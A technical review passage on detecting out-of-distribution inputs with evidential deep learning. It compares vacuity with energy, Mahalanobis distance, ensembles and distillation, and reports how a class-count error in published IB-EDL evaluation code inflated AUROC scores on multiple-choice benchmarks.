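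Benchmarks often report the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, which can mean two things. Novello and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives. They set the threshold so that it flags 95% of OOD inputs, and report the share of familiar inputs that it also flags. Other researchers treat familiar inputs as the positives. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of OOD inputs that also pass. Only this second threshold can be chosen without OOD data. Li, Lu and colleagues used the second definition in their ImageNet measurement, in which more than 60% of OOD images passed.

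Novello and colleagues also warn that a finite test set can overstate a detector's AUROC by chance. They propose a conservative correction that makes the reported AUROC unlikely to exceed the true value. The correction matters most when a safety decision depends on the AUROC.

### How an extra answer option inflated published scores

A test can also go wrong because of an error in the program that computes the scores. McNamara found such an error in results that Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) published for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. Their paper, *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, introduced IB-EDL, which limits evidence with an information penalty.

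In these models, each answer letter is a class. The evidential head uses only the model's raw outputs for the letters A, B, C and D, so K is the number of letters used. "A" stands for a different answer in every question.

Li, Rügamer and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an openly available language model, on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions. For OOD data, they used school science questions from ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy and everyday-knowledge questions from CommonsenseQA. Vacuity appeared to detect all three sets well, especially with IB-EDL.

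McNamara came close to reproducing these results with the published code but not with a separate program written from scratch. The difference arose because the published code set the number of answer options to five for both ARC sets. Of the 7,787 ARC questions, 7,750 have exactly four options and only 15 have five, so the published code was collecting evidence for a letter E that almost none of the questions offered.

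McNamara then scored the same models with four classes for every set. For CommonsenseQA, whose questions really do have five options, this meant removing option E and leaving out the questions for which E was the right answer. The table shows vacuity's AUROC, with standard EDL first and IB-EDL second:

| OOD questions | Li, Rügamer and colleagues | McNamara, five classes | McNamara, four classes |
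|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.790, 0.926 | 0.866, 0.967 | 0.601, 0.670 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.748, 0.948 | 0.855, 0.961 | 0.546, 0.596 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.776, 0.855 | 0.873, 0.941 | 0.650, 0.597 |

On ARC-Easy, the AUROC for standard EDL fell from 0.855 to 0.546, which is little better than guessing, although the model's answers had not changed. Vacuity did much better on MMLU Math, a set of high-school and college mathematics questions. The published code scored this set correctly with four classes, so the AUROC there stayed at 0.918 for standard EDL and 0.865 for IB-EDL. Vacuity could therefore detect a change of subject but not a new set of science questions.

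Using the wrong number of classes hid this difference between near and far OOD data. In McNamara's own program, IB-EDL had an AUROC of 0.723 on mathematics and 0.545 on ARC-Easy when both were scored with four classes. With five classes, the AUROCs were 0.939 and 0.972, which made ARC-Easy, the nearer set, appear easier to detect.

### Why matching K matters

McNamara's first proposition covers the case in which the program adds the same number of empty classes to every question, familiar or not. If the program adds m classes without evidence, K and S both grow by m, and a vacuity of u becomes

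u′ = u (K + m) / (K + m u).

This expression always increases with u, so the questions keep the same ranking by vacuity and the AUROC doesn't change. For example, adding a fifth class to four changes vacuities of 0.040 and 0.045 to 0.0495 and 0.0556.

The ranking can change if only the OOD questions get the extra class. Suppose the vacuity is 0.040 for an OOD question and 0.045 for a familiar one. The extra class raises the OOD question's vacuity to 0.0495, so it now looks less familiar than the other question. McNamara showed this with one fixed set of outputs for ARC-Challenge. Adding one empty class to the OOD questions raised the AUROC from 0.570 to 0.842, and adding four raised it to 0.922. Adding the same classes to both the OOD and the familiar questions left it at 0.570 every time.

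Adding a class leaves an input's vacuity unchanged only if the new class's Dirichlet parameter equals the average of the others, S / K. With four classes and a strength of 100, that average is 25, so the letter E would need 24 units of evidence. This is unlikely, because training pushes the evidence for wrong answers towards zero.

The second proposition covers a program that uses the wrong K only in the numerator of K / S. The strength S is correct, but every OOD vacuity is multiplied by 5/4 = 1.25. Suppose that familiar and OOD questions have the same distribution of vacuities, between 0.10 and 0.12, so the true AUROC is 0.5. Multiplying by 1.25 moves the OOD values to between 0.125 and 0.15, above every familiar value, so the measured AUROC is 1.

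The example also shows that the error distorts scores most when vacuity varies little within each set. This may be why it inflated IB-EDL's scores more than standard EDL's, since IB-EDL penalizes very large amounts of evidence.

The numerator error doesn't affect the top expected probability, which doesn't use K / S, but the published code also wrongly included letter E when it computed the probabilities. On ARC-Easy, correcting this reduced the AUROC of standard EDL's top probability from 0.871 to 0.547. An ordinary fine-tuned model scored 0.581 in the original paper, so most of the evidential model's apparent advantage disappears. One likely reason is that softmax can give a missing option almost no probability, while an evidential head always gives it at least 1 / S.

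Dividing a score by its maximum for the number of classes does not solve the problem. McNamara tried this with entropy on CommonsenseQA, using standard EDL and the published code. The AUROC was 0.855 with five options and 0.648 with four.

### How far the error spread and what remains uncertain

McNamara traced the five-option setting to the code for Laplace-LoRA, an earlier method for estimating the uncertainty of fine-tuned language models. The IB-EDL code inherited it, as did later work such as C-LoRA. Researchers often reuse earlier evaluation code to keep results comparable, but this also copies any mistakes in the code.

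The same error is unlikely with an ordinary image classifier or a cloned policy with a fixed list of actions, because the number of outputs, K, is constant. A CIFAR-10 network, for example, has ten outputs for any image. But if a policy chooses only among the actions available in the current state, K varies, and its vacuities are not directly comparable between states.

McNamara repeated the tests on a second language model, Qwen3.5-9B. With four classes, standard EDL had an AUROC of 0.881 on mathematics and 0.376 on ARC-Easy. The second score is below 0.5 because the model usually assigned more evidence to the supposedly unfamiliar ARC-Easy questions than to the familiar ones, perhaps because the ARC-Easy questions were easier.

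When K was matched, IB-EDL no longer had a clear advantage as a detector. It was slightly better than standard EDL on both ARC sets, but worse on mathematics in all three of McNamara's comparisons. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) also tested IB-EDL models trained on OpenBookQA, using MMLU questions as OOD data and scores other than vacuity. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.68 in one set of results and 0.62 in another, compared with 0.83 and 0.74 for the top probability.

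The study's corrected AUROCs are less certain than the error it found, because each comes from a single training run, while the inflation follows from arithmetic on fixed outputs. For IB-EDL on mathematics, the AUROCs from the published code and McNamara's program differed by 0.142. The study also covers only multiple-choice questions and two evidential methods, and McNamara doubts whether a new set of similar science questions should count as OOD. The study does not challenge IB-EDL's main purpose of making a model's stated confidence match its accuracy, and McNamara's IB-EDL models were still well calibrated.

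McNamara recommends reporting K for both the familiar and the OOD data, checking it against the actual number of answer options, and treating any comparison with different values of K as uninterpretable. Running a second sample of familiar questions through the code meant for OOD data would also have exposed the error. The AUROC between the two familiar samples should be close to 0.5, and a much higher value means that the code treats them differently.

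### A checklist for a credible test

A reader should be able to find the following in a report of a vacuity detector's performance:

- The loss, the evidence function, λ, and the value of K for each data set.
- The source and size of the calibration data, the threshold, and the false-alarm rate it was meant to give.
- The measured false-alarm rate on fresh familiar data, for each class or action and, for a policy, for whole runs.
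- The share of inputs flagged at that threshold in each OOD set, listed separately from near to far.
- The AUROC for each OOD set, and a statement of which group counts as positive for any other measure.
- Confirmation that the final OOD sets played no part in training or in choosing settings.
- The variation between several training runs, since a single run can be lucky.
- The score of an ordinary softmax network's top probability on the same data.
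- The AUROC when familiar data take the place of OOD data, which should be about 0.5.
- The expected share of OOD inputs in actual use, and the share of alarms that would then be right.

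## Choosing between vacuity and other detectors

Vacuity requires a network trained with a special loss. In most direct comparisons, it detects out-of-distribution inputs no better than scores that any ordinary classifier already provides. It does worse than methods that train several networks, though those methods take more compute.

### What each detector needs

| Detector | Score | Training beyond one ordinary network | Work per input |
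|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 1 minus the top softmax probability | None | One pass |
| Energy | Minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials | None | One pass |
| Vacuity | K / S | Retraining with an evidential loss | One pass |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the features to the nearest class mean | One pass over the training data | One pass and a distance for each class |
| Ensemble | Disagreement between networks | Several more networks | One pass per network |
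| Distilled ensemble | Spread of one predicted Dirichlet distribution | Several networks, then one that imitates them | One pass |

None of these needs OOD data in its basic form, but all of them need held-out familiar data for the alarm threshold.

Photographs A and B from the first section have energies of −2.4 and −5.4, so A looks less familiar. Vacuity from an exponential head ranks inputs in the same order as energy computed from the same outputs, so an evidential network can outperform energy only if its training produces better outputs.

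Mahalanobis distance ignores the outputs and uses the features that feed the last layer. The engineer computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary within classes. For a new input with features z, the score is the smallest value over all classes of

(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The covariance matters because features can vary by different amounts. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 within each class. An input one unit from the nearest mean scores 1 if the difference is in the first feature and 100 if it is in the second.

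The networks in an ensemble should agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The main drawback is training time. In the benchmark published with *probly*, training on ImageNet took about 3 hours for a single network and about 25 for an ensemble, using one modern graphics processor. On CIFAR-10, a single network took half an hour and an ensemble took 5 hours.

### Vacuity against an ordinary network

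The same benchmark compares 23 methods, and for the standard evidential network and the Posterior Network, a density-based variant, it uses vacuity as the OOD score. The AUROCs below are averages over three training runs:

| Detector | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Standard evidential network | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
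| Posterior Network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper on the same ten | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

The ordinary network beat vacuity in all four columns. On ImageNet the gaps were about 0.04, much larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 they were smaller, and the evidential network's far-OOD result varied by 0.022 between runs, as much as the gap.

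The ensemble's advantage over one ordinary network was clear on far ImageNet images but only 0.006 on near ones. The credal wrapper improved detection using the same ten networks, without further training. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives each class, and scores the input by the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible within those ranges. If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 in a two-class problem, the entropy can be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.97 bits, so the score is 0.50. For anyone who already has an ensemble, the wrapper is worth trying before training more networks.

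*Don't Collapse Your Features* adds an energy score and a plain Mahalanobis distance to the comparison. The familiar images are again CIFAR-10, and the new objects come from 50 classes of CIFAR-100 that have no counterpart in CIFAR-10:

| Detector | House numbers | New objects | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 |
| Energy | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.948 |
| Vacuity | 0.843 | 0.795 | 0.937 |
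| Mahalanobis distance, final features | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 |
| Distance to a near neighbour | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 |
| Multi-scale Mahalanobis (GOEN) | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 |

Vacuity detected house numbers about as well as the energy score did, but it scored 0.06 lower on new objects, which are closer to the training data and harder to detect. The evidential network also classified less accurately, at 82% against 87% for the ordinary network that supplied the energy score. In this test, retraining with an evidential loss lowered accuracy without improving detection.

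### Why evidential results vary so much

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) report a much better detection result for evidential networks. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the OOD data, their standard evidential network reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.84 in the table above and the 0.75 that Carlotti and colleagues measured.

One likely reason is the regularisation weight, λ. Shen and colleagues set it to 0.0001 by default, while *probly* raises the weight of its penalty to 1.0 on CIFAR-10. Smaller values improved detection in Shen and colleagues' experiments, so the other tests may understate what a tuned evidential network can do. Shen and colleagues also scored inputs by mutual information instead of vacuity, and the networks differed.

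Their comparison, however, includes only evidential methods. Without an ordinary network, an energy score or an undistilled ensemble in the same setup, an AUROC of 0.96 does not show that the evidential loss improved anything. Pandey and Yu did include an ordinary network, and vacuity from an exponential head narrowly beat the ordinary network's top probability. A careful evidential setup can outperform an ordinary network, but an engineer should check this against one of the same size, trained with equal care.

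### Mahalanobis distance, from first place to last

The best-performing detector in *Don't Collapse Your Features* is the paper's own, GOEN, which modifies the plain Mahalanobis method. It combines features from an early stage of the network, which respond to texture, with features from the last stage, which respond to objects. It scales each feature vector to length 1 before computing distances. A small extra network then combines the distance with the similarity to the nearest class mean and the entropy of the softmax probabilities.

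That extra network needs examples of OOD inputs, and it was trained on 5,000 house-number images and random noise. The test used different house-number images from the same collection. This overlap gave no clear advantage on average, since a version trained with noise but no house numbers had an average AUROC of 0.938, against 0.937 for the default version. That result doesn't support the paper's claim that training on real, hard OOD images is crucial. The perfect score on noise is less informative because every version was trained on noise.

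A bigger problem is that the networks were not equally accurate. GOEN's classifier was 93% accurate, while the one behind the maximum-probability, energy and plain Mahalanobis scores was only 87% accurate, so some of GOEN's lead over those scores may come from a better-trained network. Its lead over the ensemble is harder to explain this way, because the ensemble was 95% accurate.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 18 methods on ImageNet, and Mahalanobis distance came first at OOD detection. The OOD inputs were ImageNet test images corrupted severely enough to lower accuracy by 27%, so the benchmark tested detection of degraded images rather than new kinds of object. Mahalanobis distance was also the only method tuned on corruptions of exactly that severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level up.

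DDU, which also measures how densely the training features surround an input, came last in their test with an AUROC of 0.675, but it beat the ordinary network in three of the four columns of the *probly* benchmark. Distance methods can therefore work very well or very poorly, depending on the choice of features, their scaling and the kind of OOD input. Trying one on any trained network takes little compute, but a good published score doesn't reliably predict how well it will do elsewhere.

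The standard evidential method came eleventh in Mucsányi and colleagues' OOD ranking, ahead of the ordinary network, which came fifteenth. This reverses the order in *probly*. Mucsányi and colleagues used corruptions instead of new classes. They also computed up to fourteen scores from each predicted distribution and reported the best one, so the evidential result may not have come from vacuity.

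### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation aims to keep what an ensemble has learned without running every network on each input. The engineer trains M ordinary networks and records the class probabilities each gives for every training image. One more network then learns to output, for each image, a Dirichlet distribution under which those M sets of probabilities are likely. Its loss is the negative log density of each set under that Dirichlet, summed over all M.

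The target is now a measured disagreement instead of a constant set through λ. A two-class example gives a rough idea of the result. With two classes, a Dirichlet distribution with mean m and variance v has strength S = m(1 − m)/v − 1. Suppose three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72. The matching strength is about 790 and K / S is 0.003. If they give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the mean is the same, but the strength is only 6.9 and K / S is 0.29.

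If two networks give 0.1 and 0.9, the matching Dirichlet strength S is 0.56. This is less than the number of classes K, so K / S is 3.6. A distilled network whose head does not add 1 to its outputs can therefore produce a vacuity above 1. Mutual information and differential entropy, which measures how widely the Dirichlet density is spread, are more natural scores for such a network.

Shen and colleagues introduced a version called bootstrap distillation. They trained an ordinary network on each of 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the training data, and distilled all 100 networks into one. The spread of the networks' predictions approximates Jürgens and colleagues' reference, which is the spread across fresh training sets. The subsets overlap heavily, so their spread should be too small. For a simple average, the standard deviation across such subsets is half of that across fresh sets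 of full size. The underestimate affects the scale of the uncertainty scores more than their ranking.

The distilled network became steadily less uncertain about familiar images as the training set grew, unlike the other evidential methods tested. Each cell in the next table gives a method's detection AUROC from mutual information, then from differential entropy, averaged over four OOD collections: house numbers, clothing, other small photographs, and corrupted versions of the familiar images.

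| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard evidential network | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Expected cross-entropy, unmasked penalty | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.71, 0.68 |
| Prior Network, trained with OOD images | 0.76, 0.80 | 0.71, 0.70 |
| Posterior Network | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.67, 0.70 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 0.20, 0.63 | 0.49, 0.55 |
| Ensemble distillation | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.76, 0.81 |
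| Bootstrap distillation | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.81 |

On CIFAR-10, training a hundred networks gained only about 0.01 over the best single-network loss, and would take 50 hours at half an hour per network. On CIFAR-100, it gained up to 0.14 over the standard evidential network when differential entropy was the score. But ordinary ensemble distillation, in which the networks differ only in their random starting weights and training order, did as well with differential entropy and better with mutual information. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from distilling the networks' disagreement, with little added by resampling the data.

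Detection improved as Shen and colleagues increased the number of bootstrap networks from 5 to 100, particularly on CIFAR-100. Even then, bootstrap distillation was weak on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.68 for the two scores. The standard evidential network performed at chance on the same images.

As with evidential training, the distilled network's output on an unfamiliar image depends on how it generalises, because it learned how much the other networks disagree from training images only. Running the full ensemble avoids this weakness because each network responds to the new image directly. Shen and colleagues did not measure how much distillation reduces detection performance.

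The Prior Network's poor results are surprising because it was the only method in the table trained on OOD images. For CIFAR-100, those images came from Tiny ImageNet, which was also one of the four test collections, yet the network detected Tiny ImageNet images with an AUROC of only 0.62 or 0.63. Shen and colleagues traced part of the problem to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages over a batch of inputs, and detection improved when they removed it. Training on OOD samples therefore doesn't guarantee a better detector, and the architecture needs testing along with the data.

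### Detecting wrong answers instead

Evidential networks do better when users care more about catching wrong answers than unfamiliar inputs. In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, the standard evidential method ranked first at predicting which ordinary ImageNet images the network had classified correctly, the Posterior Network ranked second, and Mahalanobis distance ranked last. The two evidential methods also agreed best with human annotators about which images were ambiguous, though most methods scored close together on that test.

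But the evidential networks made more mistakes to begin with, and ranking their errors well did not make up for this. When Mucsányi and colleagues let each system withhold its most uncertain predictions and measured the accuracy of the rest, the standard evidential method fell to eleventh and the ensemble came first. *probly* reports a similar result on ImageNet, where accuracy averaged over all shares of withheld predictions was 0.907 for the standard evidential network, 0.927 for the ordinary one and 0.935 for the ensemble.

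Vacuity also worked poorly for choosing which examples to label next, a task similar to requesting new demonstrations for a cloned policy. *probly* started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. Accuracy averaged over the rounds was 0.62 for the evidential network with images selected by vacuity, 0.79 for an ordinary network with random images, and 0.84 for an ensemble with images it selected itself. The evidential network may have learned poorly from so few labels, so the test doesn't show how much of the gap came from the choice of images.

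Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that users who need to tell an unfamiliar input from an ambiguous one may do better with two separate detectors, one using distances between features and one using class probabilities, than with two numbers computed from one Dirichlet distribution. They tested twelve methods that split uncertainty into an average entropy and a mutual information, and on ImageNet the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 in every case. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimated that this accounts for at most 0.45. Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary network's uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.15.

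### Evidence tied to feature density

Posterior Networks try to repair evidential learning by changing where the evidence comes from. A Posterior Network learns a probability density over the features of each class and sets

α_k = 1 + N_k × p(z | k),

where N_k is the number of training examples of class k and p(z | k) is the density of that class at the input's features z. Suppose there are 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, and the densities at z are 0.05 for cats and 0.001 for dogs. The evidence is 50 and 1, and the vacuity is 2/53, or 0.04. Far from both classes, densities of 0.00001 give 0.01 units of evidence each and a vacuity of 0.99.

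As with the density in RuleFuser, more evidence in one region leaves less for the others. But the evidence still doesn't count similar examples, because density depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature halves the density once for each dimension, so with the 16 dimensions that *probly* uses on ImageNet, the same input would have 1/65,536 as much evidence.

Natural Posterior Networks multiply a single density for all the data by the predicted class probabilities, so the evidence for class k is proportional to p(z) × p(k | z). The density-informed pseudo-counts that Carlotti and colleagues proposed in 2026 also use separate estimates of the density and the class probabilities. A Posterior Network instead fits one density per class and uses N_k × p(z | k) as the evidence, where N_k is the number of training examples in class k. By Bayes' rule, this equals N × p(z) × p(k |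 z) if N is the size of the training set and p(k) = N_k / N, so both designs would give the same evidence if every estimate were exact. In practice, a single density can be fitted to the whole training set, while a Posterior Network on ImageNet has to fit a thousand densities with about 1,300 images each, which may be one reason for its near-chance AUROCs there.

This approach has done poorly in independent tests. Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage for Posterior Networks over direct evidence on CIFAR-10. The Natural Posterior Network did far worse, with an average AUROC of 0.20 from mutual information, and *probly* found similarly low AUROCs of 0.26 on near-OOD images and 0.22 on far-OOD images. An AUROC that low means the detector usually rates OOD images as more familiar than in-distribution test images. Reversing the score would turn 0.20 into 0.80, but it would take OOD data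 to know that the score needed reversing.

Shen and colleagues looked for the cause by training a Posterior Network with only two features, which they could plot. The density was low away from the training data, as intended, but the network mapped OOD images to the same regions as familiar ones. A better density estimate cannot fix this overlap, which is called feature collapse.

### A more flexible distribution

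Other fixes keep the evidence but change the distribution or how the network learns it. Yoon and Kim's flexible evidential deep learning (F-EDL, 2025) replaces the single Dirichlet distribution with a mixture of K Dirichlet distributions. The network predicts base parameters α, an extra amount τ, and weights w_1, …, w_K that sum to 1. The k-th component has weight w_k and uses the base parameters with τ added to the parameter of class k.

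A mixture can describe an input that is clearly either a cat or a dog when the network cannot tell which. With three classes, α = (1, 1, 1), τ = 20 and weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), the two active components have parameters (21, 1, 1) and (1, 21, 1), so one puts nearly all its probability on "cat" and the other on "dog". The nearest ordinary Dirichlet distribution is (11, 11, 1), which has the same mean and total of 23. It describes an input that is a cat about half the time.

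| | Expected probability of "cat" | K / total | Standard deviation of the "cat" probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Dirichlet | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Flexible mixture | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.44 |

K divided by the total does not distinguish the two, so a detector built on the mixture needs a score that depends on its shape, such as the variance. The extra flexibility does not by itself determine what the network outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

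### Variational training

Variational methods treat the class probabilities as unknown and train the network to approximate their posterior distribution given the label. The loss is the expected cross-entropy plus an unmasked KL penalty with weight 1. Under the formula from the section on interpreting vacuity, this weight gives familiar inputs only one unit of evidence in total, or a vacuity of 0.91 with ten classes. In practice, researchers use a much smaller weight, which loosens the Bayesian justification.

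Shen and colleagues' table tests the idea fairly directly, since its second row is a variational method from before 2024. That method beat the standard squared-error method by about 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.01 to 0.04 on CIFAR-100, but its CIFAR-100 scores on individual datasets varied by 0.05 to 0.10 between runs.

VI-EDL, the variational method of 2026, also adds an output layer based on cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of the feature vector but not its length, and never exceeds 1. If the layer multiplies the similarity by 5 and an exponential converts the result to evidence, no class can get more than e⁵, or about 148 units. This cap prevents runaway evidence, but a layer that ignores length could lose some of the signal that an image is unfamiliar, because Dietterich and Guyer found that unfamiliar images mainly differ in having weaker features.

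### Possibility instead of probability

An alternative presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, replaces the underlying theory with possibility theory, which gives each hypothesis a degree between 0 and 1 and always gives the best hypothesis 1. The degrees don't have to sum to a fixed value, so total ignorance can be represented simply by giving every hypothesis a degree of 1.

For a coin, one way to set the degree of possibility of each bias is to divide its likelihood by the highest likelihood of any bias. Before any tosses, every bias has possibility 1. After 5 heads in 10 tosses, a 70% chance of heads has possibility (0.7 × 0.3 / 0.25)⁵, or 0.42. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, its possibility is about 10⁻³⁸. The degrees respond to the amount of data without the uniform prior that the Dirichlet tally needs. But a network still has to learn them from labels on familiar inputs,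 so changing the theory does not solve the problem of generalisation.

### Checking for conflict between altered copies

Conflict-aware evidential deep learning (C-EDL, 2025) is aimed partly at adversarial inputs, which an attacker has changed slightly to mislead the network. Using an already trained evidential network, it makes several copies of each input, altered in ways that shouldn't change the label, such as slightly shifting or rotating an image. It then computes the evidence for each copy. When the evidence from the copies conflicts, it lowers the evidence, which raises vacuity.

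For example, an attacker might add a faint pattern to a photograph of a cat so that the network assigns 36 units of evidence to "dog". If the pattern stops working when the image shifts by a few pixels, the network will assign evidence to different classes across the shifted copies, which exposes the attack. The check requires one pass through the network for each copy. It should help less with ordinary unfamiliar inputs that the network misreads consistently, such as a zebra whose horse-like features remain after the image shifts.

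### Adding evidence to a pretrained model

Retraining is often impractical for large models. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) leaves the pretrained classifier unchanged and trains a small module that rescales and shifts the classifier's raw outputs for each input, then uses the results as Dirichlet parameters.

A module added to a frozen pretrained model can learn how much evidence to assign without changing the class that the model prefers, because shifting all the raw outputs equally changes vacuity but not the softmax probabilities. With an exponential head, for example, subtracting 2 from each of photograph A's outputs raises its vacuity from 0.21 to 0.67. The module can't recover information that the pretrained model has discarded. Energy and Mahalanobis distance also work on a frozen model but need no module, so they are the natural baselines.

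Evidential uncertainty quantification (EUQ, ICLR 2026) applies evidence theory to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It treats the features entering the model's output layer as evidence for or against possible outputs. From this evidence, it computes two numbers in a single pass: one for conflict, which roughly corresponds to dissonance, and one for ignorance, which roughly corresponds to vacuity.

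None of the benchmarks above includes F-EDL, VI-EDL, the possibilistic method, C-EDL, the transformation network or EUQ, so they do not independently test the gains that the developers report. The results given here for GOEN and bootstrap distillation also come from their developers. Independent tests matter because the advantage of Posterior Networks largely disappeared when other researchers tested them.

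### Suitable choices

| Situation | Suitable choice |
|---|---|
| A trained classifier that cannot be retrained | Maximum probability and energy, with Mahalanobis distance as a further candidate |
| Enough computing power to train and run five to ten networks | An ensemble, scored with the credal wrapper |
| Plenty of computing power for training but little in use | A distilled ensemble, especially with many classes |
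| Examples of the expected unfamiliar inputs are available | A detector trained on some of them and tested on a different kind |
| Unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs need different responses | A feature distance for the first and softmax uncertainty for the second |
| The aim is to withhold wrong answers | An ensemble, or an ordinary network's top probability if only one network is affordable |
| An evidential network is already in use | Vacuity with a tuned λ, kept only if it beats energy from an ordinary network |
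| A cloned policy with a few actions | A softmax clone with energy first, and vacuity if it does better on near OOD runs |
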